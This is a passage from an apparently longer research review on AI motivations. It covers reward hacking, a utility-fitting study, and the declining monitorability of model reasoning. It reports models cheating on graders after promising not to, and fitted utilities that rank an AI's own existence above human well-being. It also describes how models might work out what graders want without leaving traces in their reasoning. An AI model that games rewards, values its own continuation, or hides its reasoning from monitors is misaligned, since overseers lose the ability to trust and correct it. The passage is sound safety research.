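METR had already raised a similar worry about punishing models for cheating that a monitor catches. It preferred to use the monitor to find loopholes and then close them. METR also argued that reward hacking puts well-meaning models at a disadvantage, because they are unlikely to cheat. Paul Christiano had made the same argument about imperfect rewards, and there are now real examples of the imperfections.

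Another remedy is to control which parameters training changes. Hu, Turner and colleagues let a model learn from the cheating that a monitor detected, but confined those changes to a separate set of parameters, which they deleted after training. In small models with simple monitors, the deletion prevented cheating, including kinds the monitors couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended tasks. This suggests that different tricks share some underlying mechanism, since deleting what the model had learned from detected cheating should otherwise have left the undetected tricks intact, though the shared mechanism could be a general habit of looking for shortcuts.

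A model may also act from habit in some situations and seek reward in others. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* treats reward-seeking as something a model does in particular kinds of situation. For example, a model could rely on habits of pleasing users in conversation but think explicitly about graders in programming tasks that resemble its training. A reader of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* pointed out that if a model keeps learning while people use it, selection never stops, so any prediction about its motives has to specify a time.

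So far, most of this debate has been argument about which training pressures ought to be strongest. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a framework for measuring which pressures make a given trait more common, and reports tests of it on several models and training methods. For now, the o3 results show that sensitivity to the grader can grow during reinforcement learning, but the Olmo result is a reason not to assume that it always does.

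### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Researchers have also looked for utility functions in language models the way von Neumann and Morgenstern's successors do in people, by offering choices and checking whether numbers can summarize the answers. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 models and asked which implied state of the world each model would prefer, requiring an answer of "A" or "B".

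A model may answer differently when it sees the same question again or when the options change places. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked repeatedly in both orders and recorded how often each outcome won. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), as though the model drew a slightly different utility from a bell curve each time it considered the outcome. The predicted chance of choosing x over y is

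P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, the answers are noisier and the prediction drops to about 69%. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match all the recorded choices.

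No set of averages can fit circular preferences, such as parrot over cat, cat over dog and dog over parrot, so a good fit is evidence that the model's answers are mostly not circular.

As models got larger, the fit improved, and their preferences became more decisive and less often circular. If a model chose at random, its preferences among any three outcomes would be circular 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible answer patterns are circular. For the largest models, the rate was below 1%. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense, some of them disturbing. In some cases the fitted utilities ranked an AI's own existence above human well-being. The researchers also changed one model's utilities to match the views of a citizens' assembly, and found that its political bias decreased, including in new scenarios.

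The experiment clearly shows that the answers aren't random, but it is less clear that they express what the model would try to bring about. A model that always chose option A would pick each outcome half the time once the orders were averaged, which the method counts as indifference. A model that had no preference, like Jane the electrician, would produce the same 50%, and because the model is forced to answer, the results don't distinguish the two cases.

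A bigger problem is that consistent rankings can come from knowledge rather than preferences. A model that has read about cities could rank them by population with very few circular answers, but this wouldn't show that it wanted people to move to the largest. Human writing also describes which outcomes people consider better. A larger model will have absorbed more of this information, so its answers could become more consistent even if it were only describing what a certain kind of speaker would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues deny that models merely parrot biases from their training data, because parroting should produce haphazard answers. This argument works if the data are haphazard, but much of what people write about good and bad outcomes is consistent.

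The answers may also have little influence on what the model does. In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues, based on experience with two models of August 2026, that the part that talks to users doesn't seem to control the part that writes code. He compares the talking part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who apparently wanted good relations with the Soviet Union and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. The comparison is speculative, but METR's results give it some support. Models told METR that they would never cheat, and then cheated. A utility function fitted to such statements would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

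Reward-seeking could also explain the fitted utilities. A reward-seeking model might give whatever answers it expected a grader to like. If its beliefs about the grader's preferences were consistent, its answers would be too, and the fitted utilities would describe those supposed preferences. To distinguish this from a real concern for the world, researchers could change the model's beliefs about what graders reward, repeat the fit, and check whether the utilities changed.

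### How much of a model's goal anyone can read

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that a system's goals cannot be measured objectively. It criticizes two approaches: attributing a goal to a system whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour, and assuming that goals are distinct states inside the model that researchers can find and measure. The first approach does leave a lot of freedom in which goal to attribute, since any policy maximizes some utility function. But people who disagree about whether o3 had a goal can still agree that changing its beliefs about the grader changed how often it broke a promise. Narrow questions like this seem answerable, and several of the predictions about reward maximizers and schemers depend on them.

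These questions are becoming harder to answer in practice, because much of the evidence comes from what models write down as they reason. Late o3 checkpoints sometimes discussed the grader openly. METR could confirm its suspicions about o3 because OpenAI let it examine some of the model's reasoning, which was terse but readable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on tests of models before their release, reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models' reasoning are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

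One of these tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Working out what a grader probably wants takes much less than 40 minutes, so a model with this ability could easily do it without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

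Models' written reasoning may also become harder to understand. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) studies the strange and apparently nonsensical language that sometimes appears in it. Koller proves that because RLVR rewards the final result, it puts no limit on how far the language of the reasoning can drift from ordinary usage, and that limiting the drift also limits the expected reward. In experiments, the drift appeared when models were learning to solve kinds of problems that the original model couldn't, so reasoning may be least readable where a model is learning something new.

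The alternative is to look inside the network, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to building tools that can help with safety soon. One reason is that more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in its reasoning. Some of the new tools translate internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Even an accurate translation might show only that a model was thinking about its grader, which both a reward maximizer and a schemer would have reason to do.
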